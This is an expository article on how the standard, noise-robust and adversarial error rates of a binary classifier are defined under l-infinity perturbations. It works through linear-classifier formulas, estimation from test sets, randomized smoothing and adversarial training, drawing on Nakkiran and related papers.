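# Standard, noise-robust and adversarial loss: how the errors of a binary classifier are defined under l-infinity perturbations

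## Classifiers, standard loss and the l-infinity limit on changes

A binary classifier is a rule that gives every possible input one of two labels. A spam filter, for example, labels each e-mail "spam" or "not spam". The usual score for a classifier is the share of inputs it labels wrongly. That share can depend heavily on how inputs change before they reach the classifier. A camera sensor adds random noise to a photograph, and a person who wants the classifier to fail can alter the photograph on purpose.

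Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, distinguishes these cases with three losses. Standard loss is the error rate on unmodified inputs. Noise-robust loss is the error rate after a small random change to each input. Adversarial loss is the share of inputs for which an adversary who knows the classifier can cause a wrong label with a small change. The Comparison was motivated by the puzzle that training methods of the time produced classifiers with low standard and noise-robust loss but not low adversarial loss.

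### Inputs, labels and linear classifiers

An input x is a list of n numbers, its coordinates. For a photograph, these are the brightness values of the pixels. The label y is either −1 or +1, and the classifier f maps any x to one of those two values. The definitions don't depend on how f computes its answer, so they apply to both a large neural network and a rule a person could work out by hand.

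A linear classifier has one weight per coordinate and outputs the sign of the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. With the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the input (1, 1, 2), the sum is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the output is +1. The margin is the sum multiplied by the true label. If the true label is +1, the margin is 2 and the classifier is right; if the true label is −1, the margin is −2 and the classifier is wrong. A larger positive margin means that the sum must change more before the output flips, so the margin is useful when inputs are perturbed.

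Usage varies a little. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) compares the weighted sum with a threshold b instead of zero. It also uses "margin" only for the largest distance that an error-free linear classifier can leave between its decision boundary and the nearest data.

Linear classifiers are simple but can do well. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it mislabelled only 1.6% of them.

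### The distribution D and the 0-1 loss

A classifier's error rate is defined with respect to a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label. Common kinds of input are drawn from D often and unusual ones rarely. D covers pairs because an input does not always determine its label. For example, one person's handwritten 4 can look exactly like another person's 9. Nobody can write down D for photographs or e-mails, but the theory assumes that D exists and that examples are drawn from it independently.

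The 0-1 loss scores a single draw. It is 1 if f(x) differs from y and 0 if they agree, and the usual notation is 1{f(x) ≠ y}. Standard loss is the expected value of this score over D. Suppose that f is wrong on a random draw with probability p. The score is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is 1·p + 0·(1 − p) = p. The average of the zeros and ones is therefore the same number as the probability of an error:

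standard loss = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ] = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ].

Nakkiran uses the first form, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the second. A loss of 0.04 means the classifier makes four errors per hundred draws on average. If the two labels are equally common, guessing by coin toss gives a loss of 0.5.

Practitioners do not train neural networks on this score directly, because it jumps from 0 to 1 and so gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. They instead minimise a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which can improve without any predicted label changing. Goodfellow (2018) sensibly argues in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the training loss can be adapted to make training work, but the loss used to judge a classifier should measure its actual performance.

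### Estimating standard loss from a test set

Since D is unknown, standard loss has to be estimated from a sample. The estimate is the share of examples that f gets wrong in a test set of m labelled examples not used in training. Each test example has probability p of being misclassified, independently of the others, so the observed share typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/m). A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of the observed share.

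For 10,000 test examples and the least favourable case, p = 0.5, this comes to one percentage point. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) give the same figure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, with at most ±1% at 95% confidence and at most ±2% at 99.99%. The interval is narrower when errors are rare. One network in their study correctly labelled 95.9% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, so its estimated standard loss was 4.1%, with an interval from 3.7% to 4.5%. The 0-1 loss works the same way with ten labels as with two.

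Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder bound that holds for every f and every D, with no approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses it to relate observed error to true error. The chance that the estimate misses by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2mt²). With m = 10,000, the bound is 5% at t ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points.

These margins hold only if f was chosen independently of the test examples. A program that memorised the test set would make no errors on it but could be useless on any other data. Milder forms of the problem arise when researchers compare many models on one test set and keep the best one. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists this kind of overfitting among the standing criticisms of benchmarks.

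### What a low standard loss covers

If the standard loss of f is 2%, then f will mislabel about 20 of every 1,000 fresh draws from D. The loss is only an average, so all 20 may belong to one uncommon type of input. It also measures errors only under D, so reversing f's answers on any set of inputs that has probability zero under D does not change it.

The guarantee can fail even when the new data are collected to match the old. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand classes, by drawing on the same image sources and repeating the original selection and labelling as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The network that scored 95.9% on the old CIFAR-10 images scored 89.7% on the new ones, far below its interval of 95.5% to 96.3%.

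The researchers attributed most of the drop to a difference between the old distribution and the new one. Keeping only the easiest of the new candidate images nearly restored the original ImageNet scores. The results count against overfitting to the old test sets, because the models kept almost the same ranking on the new images and the better ones lost less accuracy. The statistical margin of error was sound, but it applied only to images from the old distribution, which is narrower than what most readers of a benchmark have in mind.

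Goodfellow distinguishes two ways an attacker can make matters worse. The attacker can choose inputs that the distribution would hardly ever produce, or find one misclassified input and send it repeatedly, in which case an error rate of 1% on independent draws offers no protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel by a quarter of its range in the most harmful direction, the error rate of the classifier of 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

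### The l-infinity ball is a cube

Noise-robust loss and adversarial loss also start from a draw (x, y) from D, but the classifier receives x + Δ, where Δ is a change to the input. The change needs a limit because otherwise an adversary could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

Nakkiran limits the l-infinity norm of Δ, written ‖Δ‖∞, which is the largest absolute value among its coordinates. The change (0.03, −0.01, 0.02) has l-infinity norm 0.03. The l-infinity ball of radius ε is the set of all changes that move no coordinate by more than ε. Mathematicians use "ball" for the set of all points within a given distance of a centre, whatever its shape. This ball is a cube, because each coordinate can range from −ε to ε independently of the others. With two coordinates it is a square of side 2ε, and with n coordinates it has 2ⁿ corners, where every coordinate has moved by the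 full ε.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, represent a colour image of h by w pixels as 3hw numbers between 0 and 1, with one number each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, so n = 3,072. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, set ε to 8/255 for these images, or about 0.031. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The other 3,071 values can each change by up to 8 as well, independently of one another. If we count only whole numbers and assume that every value can move by 8 in both directions without passing 0 or 255, the cube around one photograph contains 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with about 3,780 digits, which is far too many to check one by one.

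Changes of this size are hard to see, but not always invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports attacks with the same limit of 8/255 on models that take both images and text. The attacked images differed from the originals by an average of 0.067 on a learned measure of how different two images look, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for re-saving as a high-quality JPEG. A viewer looking closely could spot the change in a minority of the images.

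The main alternative to the cube is the l2 ball, which limits straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The RobustBench limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker can move a single value by half its range, or move all 3,072 values equally by only about 2.3/255 each. The cube limits each value separately to a change of 8/255, so all of them can move that far together. A corner of the cube is therefore about 1.74 from the centre in l2 distance, well outside the l2 ball.

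### Why work on images adopted the cube, and what it leaves out

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible classifier should not react to a change that is smaller than the precision of the data in every coordinate. A digital image with 8 bits per value, for example, discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. This argument justifies limiting the change in each coordinate separately, but it does not justify a limit of 8/255, which is eight times the precision of such an image.

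Goodfellow's 2018 lecture makes a later case for the cube, based on labels. Judging f on altered images requires correct labels for them, and asking people to label each one is slow and expensive. Copying the original image's label to everything near it avoids that work. For the copied labels to be correct, a good measure of distance should put harmless changes close to the original and changes of class far away.

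Goodfellow compared distance measures on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. In l2 distance, the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves an image of a 4 by 4.8 but leaves it recognizable as a 4. An l2 ball large enough to include the noisy image could therefore also include a different digit. In l-infinity distance, the noise moves the image by 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits. Different digits are farther apart in this measure because turning a 4 into a 9 requires adding a stroke, which changes a few pixels a lot. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the correct label, regardless of whether people can see the change.

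That is a decent argument for images of pen strokes, but a weaker one for photographs. The cube excludes many changes that no viewer would mind. Sliding a picture one pixel to the left alters the values along every sharp edge by far more than 8/255. Croce and colleagues name spatial shifts and colour changes among the alternatives under study, and they call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. The l-infinity norm also assigns the same size to changes that look different. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the example of altering one corner pixel by ε and altering the whole image by ε. Outside images, the measure may make no sense. Goodfellow notes that for malware, the relevant changes are edits that leave the program's function intact.

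Much of the field accepted these limits knowingly. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), researchers first studied norm-bounded changes as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping that its solution would carry over to other settings, but the best solutions so far had not seemed to do so. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of adversarial machine learning, still described the toy problem as largely unsolved. Researchers still use the cube because it is exact, easy to compute with and shared by many existing results.

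### The three formulas and their origin

In the formulas below, E is the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from D. The change Δ ranges over the cube ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε; avg_Δ is the average over Δ drawn uniformly at random from that cube, and max_Δ is the largest value over all Δ in it.

| Loss | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ] | The probability that f gives the wrong label to a fresh example |
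| Noise-robust | E[ avg_Δ 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ] | The probability that f gives the wrong label to a fresh example after a uniformly random change from the cube |
| Adversarial | E[ max_Δ 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ] | The probability that a fresh example has at least one change in the cube that makes f give the wrong label |

All three definitions are Nakkiran's, with his second expected value written here as avg_Δ. Each compares the classifier's answer with y, the label of the unaltered input.

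Nakkiran credits the adversarial formula to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their version trains a network by finding the parameters that minimise E[ max L ], where L is any suitable loss, such as cross-entropy, and the maximum is over any set of allowed changes. They trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald. They chose the l-infinity ball for their experiments because earlier work had treated it as a natural choice, and they called for fuller notions of similarity between images. Nakkiran dropped the minimisation, held f fixed, and used the 0-1 loss and the l-infinity ball, which turned the training objective into a score that can be read as a probability.

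Goodfellow and colleagues had already used random changes from the same cube, training a network on images with uniform noise between −ε and ε added to every pixel as a control for their adversarial training experiments. Nakkiran's formula uses that noise to evaluate a trained classifier.

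## Noise-robust loss: the average over random changes

Nakkiran's formula for noise-robust loss averages over all changes Δ to a single example, then averages the results over examples. The draw of Δ does not depend on x, y or f.

### Independent noise on every coordinate

"Uniformly" means that any two regions of the cube with equal volume have equal probability. The cube's volume is (2ε)ⁿ, so the probability density is 1/(2ε)ⁿ everywhere inside it. This is the product of n factors of 1/(2ε), the density of a single uniform draw between −ε and ε. A uniform draw from the cube is therefore the same as n independent uniform draws from that interval, one per coordinate. The l2 ball lacks this property, because a large change to one coordinate limits how much the others can change.

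The change to one coordinate has mean 0 and variance ε²/3, the average of t² for t between −ε and ε, so its standard deviation is ε/√3, or about 0.58ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the Euclidean length of a random change is close to ε√(n/3) = 32ε, or about 1.0, compared with 1.74 for a corner of the cube. In the l-infinity norm, the size of a random change is nearly always close to ε. The probability that all 3,072 coordinates stay within 0.99ε is 0.99³⁰⁷², about 4 in 100 trillion. Random noise is therefore about as large as an adversary's change in this norm, but it does less harm because the signs of its coordinates don't depend on the classifier.

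### The share of the cube that f gets wrong

For a single example, the inner average is the fraction of the volume of the cube around x where f predicts the wrong label. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) calls this fraction the "local probability of error". More recent work usually gives the complement, the probability that the prediction stays correct. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, calls this complement probabilistic robustness and defines it for any noise distribution, including the uniform one.

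Because the noise-robust loss is an average over examples, it doesn't show how the errors are spread among them. A loss of 1% can mean that f is wrong throughout the cube around one example in a hundred and right everywhere else. In that case, f gets those examples wrong even without noise. The loss is also 1% if f is wrong on 1% of the cube around every example. The standard loss may then be zero, even though f is wrong at some points near every example. Robey and colleagues distinguish the two cases by counting an example as an error only if f is wrong on more than a set fraction of its cube.

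### The formula for a linear classifier

A linear classifier that receives x + Δ computes the sum

(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) + (w₁Δ₁ + … + wₙΔₙ).

The first bracket is the original weighted sum, and the second is a random term. Each wᵢΔᵢ has mean 0 and variance wᵢ²ε²/3. Since the coordinates are independent, the variances add up to ε²/3 times the sum of the squared weights. The random term therefore has standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√3, where ‖w‖₂ is the l2 norm of the weights.

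For an example with a positive margin, f makes an error when the random term points away from the correct label and is larger than the margin. The term is equally likely to point either way, so the label itself makes no difference. If many weights of similar size contribute, the central limit theorem makes the term approximately normal, and

chance of error ≈ Φ( −√3 · margin / (ε‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The average of this chance over D is the noise-robust loss.

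The margin divided by ‖w‖₂ is the straight-line distance from x to the decision boundary, so the formula depends only on this distance in units of ε/√3. Doubling all the weights therefore doesn't change the chance of error. An example with margin 0 has a 50% chance of error. With a negative margin, the chance is above 50% but usually below 100%, because noise sometimes pushes a misclassified input back to the correct side.

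Suppose all 3,072 weights equal 1 and ε is 8/255. The standard deviation of the random term is then almost exactly 1. The chance of error is 16% for an example with margin 1, 2.3% for margin 2, and 0.14% for margin 3. The noise changes thousands of coordinates, but the positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

Nakkiran's proofs use Chernoff–Hoeffding bounds, which hold for any weights, instead of the normal approximation. Applied to the random term alone, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of error at a positive margin to at most exp(−margin² / (2ε²‖w‖₂²)). In the example above, the bound is 23% at margin 3, which is much higher than the actual chance of error. At margin 10, it is below one in ten million.

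### When the normal approximation is poor

The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the gap between the true probability and its normal approximation by a constant times Σ|wᵢ|³ / (Σwᵢ²)^(3/2). This ratio is 1/√n for n equal weights, so the approximation improves as n grows. If one weight dominates, the ratio is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

In the extreme case, only the first weight differs from zero. If it equals 1, the random term is Δ₁, which is uniform between −ε and ε and not approximately normal. The exact chance of error is (1 − margin/ε)/2 for margins between −ε and ε, and zero for larger ones. The normal formula gives 19% at a margin of ε/2, where the true chance is 25%, and 4.2% at a margin of ε, where the true chance is zero.

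Estimates of very small probabilities can be unreliable even when no weight dominates, because the theorem limits the absolute error but not the relative error. For example, an estimate of one in a billion could be wrong by a large factor.

The chance of error can in principle be computed exactly. *Volume of Hypercubes Clipped by Hyperplanes and Combinatorial Identities* (Cho and Kim, 2015) gives a known formula for the volume of a cube on one side of a flat cut, as a sum over the corners on that side. Take the weights (2, −1, 0.5), the input (1, 1, 2) and the label +1, which give a margin of 2, and let ε = 1. Only two of the cube's eight corners are on the wrong side, with weighted sums of −1.5 and −0.5. The volume on the wrong side is therefore (1.5³ − 0.5³) / (3! · 2 · 1 · 0.5) = 3.25/6, or about 0.54. The whole cube has volume 8, so the chance of error is 6.8%. The normal formula gives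 6.5%, which is surprisingly close for three unequal weights. With ε = 0.5, no corner is on the wrong side and the true chance is zero, but the normal formula gives 0.13%.

With 3,072 coordinates, the sum can have too many terms to compute, and there is probably no general shortcut. Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing this volume exactly is #P-hard (recounted in Gunluk 2026, *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*). This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Approximation is much easier. Ando and Kijima found an efficient algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the true volume without using random numbers, and Gunluk extends such guarantees to a class of curved cuts. Because the error is relative, these algorithms also work for the small probabilities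 that the normal formula gets wrong.

### Noise inside the classifier

Consider a new classifier that draws a fresh Δ from the cube each time it receives an input, and then returns f(x + Δ). Its answers are random, so its standard loss averages over its own draws as well as over D:

Pr[ new classifier is wrong ] = E[ avg_Δ 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ].

The right-hand side is the noise-robust loss of f. The equality holds exactly for every f and every D, because the average is the same whether the noise comes from a sensor or from the classifier.

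The margins of error for standard loss therefore also apply to noise-robust loss, and one noisy copy of each test example is enough to estimate it. The equality also suggests that we can train for low noise-robust loss by treating noisy copies as ordinary training data. Robey and colleagues trace this technique to Holmström and Koistinen in 1992. They add that it has not generally produced classifiers sufficiently robust to small perturbations, which fits the puzzle that motivated Nakkiran.

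A majority-vote classifier applies f to many noisy copies of x and returns the most frequent answer. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) describes the usual version, randomized smoothing, which uses Gaussian noise. If f is wrong on 30% of the cube around every example, the classifier that adds noise once is wrong 30% of the time, but the majority vote is never wrong. If f is wrong on 60% of every cube, the majority vote is always wrong. Since the majority vote is wrong only where f is wrong on at least half of the cube, its standard loss is at most twice the noise-robust loss of f.

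For a linear classifier f, the vote has the same standard loss as f, however large ε is. The random term is symmetric around zero, so f gives most noisy copies the same answer as the original input. The noise-robust loss, however, approaches 50% as ε grows.

For other classifiers, the vote can be worse than f. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) points out that smoothing can introduce training errors in a classifier that had none. Suppose f outputs +1 only in a strip narrower than ε, and every example labeled +1 lies in this strip. More than half of the cube around each of these examples is outside the strip, so the vote mislabels them all.

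Researchers use the vote because its answer provably cannot change within a radius they can calculate from how often f gives each answer under noise. *Denoised Smoothing* notes that more noise makes the vote more robust but less accurate. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies a version that randomises the network's weights as well as its input. All such guarantees apply only to the vote, so a low noise-robust loss does not give f itself a guaranteed radius.

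### Rounding, and robustness as a radius

Rounding is a natural source of noise from the cube. Rounding a value to the nearest multiple of a step s moves it by at most s/2. Engineers often model the rounding error as uniform on [−s/2, s/2] and independent of the signal. Under this assumption, the error rate of f on rounded inputs is its noise-robust loss with ε = s/2.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, studied this case with a radius instead of a loss. For a given input x, they looked for the smallest noise radius at which the output of f changes with at least a chosen probability q (written ε in the paper), which was 1.5% in their main experiments. For l-infinity noise, the radius is half the side of the cube from which the noise is drawn. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial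 perturbations*, had used a similar definition with noise drawn from the surface of a sphere.

A loss measures how often f fails at a fixed amount of noise, whereas a radius measures how much noise it takes for f to fail at a fixed rate. For a linear classifier, we can get the radius from the loss by setting the normal formula equal to 1.5% and solving for the noise, which gives about 0.80 · margin/‖w‖₂ for a correctly classified input.

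The two measures also differ in what they count as a failure. Franceschi and colleagues compare f(x + Δ) with f(x), not with the true label y. A classifier that outputs +1 for every input therefore has an infinite radius, but its noise-robust loss is 50% if the labels are equally common.

For linear classifiers, Franceschi and colleagues proved that the noise radius equals the distance an adversary needs times a factor that typically grows with √n but is about 1 when only one weight is nonzero. They extended the result to neural networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat around the input. From this they predicted that an image can be rounded in steps of up to twice the noise radius before the network's answer changes.

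They tested the prediction on 8,000 ImageNet images with VGG-19, then a standard image network. For each image, they searched for the smallest number of bits that left the network's label unchanged. The prediction was a good approximation, and most images kept their label with only about 3 bits, despite visible distortion. Three bits allow eight levels, and if they are evenly spaced, rounding changes a value by up to about 16/255, twice the limit RobustBench sets for attacks on CIFAR-10 images.

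The agreement is impressive, but plain rounding would have been a harder test. Neighbouring pixels in a patch of clear sky have almost the same value and round in the same direction, so their errors are not independent. Franceschi and colleagues applied dithering, a common technique that breaks up such patterns and makes the errors more like random noise. They did this to improve the images' appearance, but it also brought the images closer to the theory's assumptions.

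### Sensor noise, correlated noise and repeated attempts

A classifier with low noise-robust loss also makes few errors under unstructured sensor noise of the assumed size. The exact distribution of the noise often matters little. For a linear classifier with many weights of comparable size, the central limit theorem also applies to other independent noise, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε/√3 per coordinate causes almost the same error rate.

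In the example with 3,072 equal weights, doubling the noise size ε raises the chance of error at margin 3 from 0.14% to 6.8%. People tolerate much more noise than the image networks of the late 2010s did. According to the review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), people still identified 50–60% of objects at a level of uniform noise that reduced every tested network to 6.25%, the rate for guessing among 16 categories.

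Correlated changes can cause even more errors. If all coordinates move by the same random amount between −ε and ε, as when the lighting of a photograph changes, each coordinate still has the same distribution as before, but the terms no longer cancel. With 3,072 equal weights, the standard deviation of the random term rises from 1 to about 56, and the chance of error for an example with margin 3 rises from 0.14% to 48%.

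Neural networks are sensitive to correlation too. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the true distribution of noise is rarely known in practice and that uniform and Gaussian noise are only illustrations. They trained a noise generator to cause as many errors as possible within the cube. It produced noise on a coarse grid and then enlarged it smoothly, so that neighbouring pixels changed together. On CIFAR-10 images that a network had classified correctly, 99.30% of answers stayed correct under uniform noise of up to 8/255, compared with 91.10% under the generator's noise, even though the generator did not receive the image as input. At 16/255 the figures were 97.26% and 73.25%. Ordinary sensor noise would probably do less harm, because the generator was trained to cause errors. But the experiment shows that a result for uniform noise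 may not hold for other noise within the same cube.

Training on one kind of noise does not reliably help with another. Geirhos (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not become robust to uniform noise, and vice versa. The networks did outperform people on the distortion they were trained on. A low noise-robust loss may therefore reflect training on uniform noise more than general robustness to perturbations.

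The loss also counts only one random draw per example, so it is a poor model of an attacker who can try again. If f is wrong on 1% of the cube around some input, one noisy copy has a 1% chance of fooling it, but 69 independent copies have about a 50% chance of at least one success. This attacker needs no knowledge of f. Someone who knows f can search for the wrong part of the cube directly, so its size hardly matters.

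## Adversarial loss: the worst change, chosen by an adversary that knows the classifier

Adversarial loss measures what an adversary who knows f can achieve, by replacing the average over the cube with a maximum:

adversarial loss = E[ max_Δ 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ], with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The formula, read from the outside in, gives the order of events. The classifier f is fixed first, and then an example (x, y) is drawn from D. The adversary chooses Δ last, so it can choose a different change for each example.

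### One bad point is enough

The score is either 0 or 1. Its maximum over the cube is 1 if at least one Δ makes f give the wrong label, and 0 if no Δ does. Zhao accordingly writes the same quantity as a probability:

adversarial loss = Pr[ some Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε gives f(x + Δ) ≠ y ].

The adversarial loss counts an example as an error if f is wrong anywhere in the cube around it, however small the wrong region is. If f is wrong on 1% of the cube around every example, the noise-robust loss is 1% and the adversarial loss is 100%. If f is wrong at only a single point of each cube, the noise-robust loss is zero and the adversarial loss is still 100%. Examples that f gets wrong without any perturbation also count, because Δ = 0 belongs to the cube.

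*On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) describes the same loss with sets. Let A be the set of inputs that f labels +1. The expansion of A contains every input x whose surrounding cube touches A, meaning that x is within ε of some point of A in every coordinate. The adversary can make f misclassify an example labelled −1 if x lies in the expansion of A, and an example labelled +1 if x lies in the expansion of the complement of A.

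The two expansions overlap in a band around the decision boundary. If x is in the band, f gives both answers within the cube around x, so the adversary can cause an error whatever the label is. Outside the band, f gives the same answer throughout the cube, so an error occurs only if f already misclassifies x. The adversarial loss is therefore the probability that x falls in the band plus the probability that x falls outside it and is misclassified.

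The best classifier is harder to find under adversarial loss than under standard loss. To minimise standard loss, f should give the more common label at each x, regardless of its answers at other points. Under adversarial loss, the answer at one point affects every example whose cube contains that point. Awasthi and colleagues stress that the best f therefore can't be chosen one input at a time.

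### The worst change for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier the maximum has an exact formula, which Nakkiran derives in the course of a proof. After the change, the margin is

margin + (y·w₁Δ₁ + … + y·wₙΔₙ),

and the adversary wants it to be as small as possible. Since the coordinates of Δ can move independently within the cube, the adversary can minimise each term separately. The term y·wᵢΔᵢ cannot fall below −ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value at Δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). For an example labelled +1, the worst change thus moves each coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight. For an example labelled −1, it moves each coordinate with the sign. The terms add up to

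smallest margin in the cube = margin − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the l1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. The classifier is right throughout the cube if this number is positive, so

adversarial loss = Pr[ margin ≤ ε‖w‖₁ ].

When the two sides are equal, the worst input lies exactly on the decision boundary, and Nakkiran counts this case as an error.

The weights (2, −1, 0.5) have l1 norm 3.5, and the input (1, 1, 2) with label +1 has margin 2. At ε = 1, the worst change is (−1, 1, −1), which turns the input into (0, 2, 1) and lowers the margin to −1.5. Only 6.8% of the cube of allowed changes puts the input on the wrong side of the boundary, but the adversary chooses the worst corner. At ε = 0.5, the smallest margin in the cube is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25, so no allowed change causes an error. The adversary starts to succeed at ε = 2/3.5, or about 0.57, where the smallest margin reaches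 zero.

An example with a positive margin stays correctly classified under attack until ε reaches margin/‖w‖₁, which is the l-infinity distance from x to the decision boundary. The l1 norm appears only because Δ is limited to a cube. Zhao gives the rule for other limits, and for an l2 ball of radius ε the largest possible drop in the margin is ε‖w‖₂.

With 3,072 weights equal to 1 and ε = 8/255, the adversary can lower every margin by about 96. Uniform noise from the same cube shifts the weighted sum by a standard deviation of about 1, so it will almost never cause an example with margin 10 to be misclassified, although the adversary easily can. Each coordinate contributes at most 0.032 to the adversary's reduction, but the total is large because all 3,072 contributions have the same sign.

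The worst Δ depends on y and the signs of the weights, but not on x. Against a linear classifier, the adversary therefore needs only two changes: one for all examples labelled +1 and its opposite for all examples labelled −1.

### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Adversarial loss scores a classifier that somebody has already built. To build one, Mądry and colleagues minimise the version with a smooth loss L, such as cross-entropy:

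min over f of E[ max_Δ L(f, x + Δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the problem of attacking a given network, and the outer minimum is that of training a network to withstand the attack. In each training step, the algorithm searches for the most harmful Δ for every example in a small batch, then adjusts the parameters as if the altered inputs were ordinary training data. It repeats the search at the next step because adjusting the parameters can change which Δ is most harmful.

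For a linear classifier, the maximum can be calculated without a search. Cross-entropy falls as the margin grows, so its largest value in the cube is its value at margin − ε‖w‖₁. Training is then ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin, and a weight is worth having only if it adds more to the margins than to ε‖w‖₁. Neural networks have no such formula, so the algorithm has to approximate the maximum with a gradient-based search.

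Mądry and colleagues point out that a small inner maximum is a guarantee, since it covers every allowed change, not only those that known attacks produce. The average of this maximum also bounds the adversarial loss. With two labels, f makes an error only if it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, and the cross-entropy is then at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case cross-entropy averages 0.07, the adversarial loss is therefore at most about 10%. The argument holds only for the true maximum, because a search that misses the worst Δ gives too low a value.

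The lowest possible adversarial loss can be well above zero, even when f can be any classifier. If two examples have opposite labels and their coordinates differ by at most 2ε, their cubes share at least one point. Since f gives that point a single label, the adversary can make f misclassify at least one of the two examples. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) recounts an exact version of this argument for balanced labels and extends it to unbalanced ones. In the balanced case, the lowest possible adversarial loss is half the largest share of inputs labelled +1 that can be matched with inputs labelled −1 at a distance of at most 2ε. If that share is 20%, the lowest possible loss is 10%.

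The obstacle disappears if the two classes are far enough apart. Suppose that any two inputs with different labels differ by at least 0.7 in some coordinate. Then cubes with a radius below 0.35 around them do not overlap, so some classifier has an adversarial loss of zero, though it may be hard to find.

### What the adversary knows

Nakkiran describes an adversary who knows f and x. In the formula, however, the choice of Δ can also depend on the label y, because the maximum is taken inside the average over pairs (x, y).

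*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) explicitly defines the adversary as two functions, one for each label, that each assign a changed input to every x. Pydi and Jog prove that, for any reasonable f, the best pair of functions reaches exactly the adversarial loss given by the formula. They also show that an adversary gains nothing by choosing Δ at random.

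The adversary must know the label to be sure of maximizing the loss. An adversary that sees only f and x, and flips the answer of f wherever possible, turns correct answers into errors but also corrects existing errors. Suppose that the allowed perturbations can produce either answer on every example. If f is wrong on 10% of the examples, flipping gives a loss of 90%, while an adversary that also knows the label leaves the existing errors alone and achieves 100%. If f is wrong on 60% of the examples, flipping lowers the loss to 40%.

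A cleverer adversary without access to y could use D to find the less likely label for x and push f towards it. Suppose a handwritten shape is a 4 in 70% of cases and a 9 in the rest. This adversary makes f answer 9, which is wrong 70% of the time, while an adversary who sees the label can make f wrong every time. At each x in the band, the gap between their success rates is the probability of the less likely label. Averaged over D, this gap cannot exceed the lowest standard loss that any classifier can achieve. Nakkiran's wording and his formula therefore give nearly the same value when the input almost determines the label, as in most clear photographs, but they can differ a lot when the labels are noisy.

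The formula also keeps y as the correct answer after the change, which not every definition of adversarial error does.

The definition of adversarial loss sets no limit on the adversary's computing power. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, note that definitions of this type only require a bad input to exist, although finding it might be computationally infeasible, and that they assume full access to the classifier, the true labels and the distribution. A classifier with low adversarial loss is thus protected against adversaries with any amount of computing power, but a high loss does not prove that anyone can find the bad inputs.

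Pinot and colleagues consider the assumptions highly unrealistic for a self-driving car, because the adversary could alter every image the camera might receive on any trip. This is a fair objection to using the loss to predict accidents. It matters less if the purpose is a guarantee, which should hold against unlikely attacks too.

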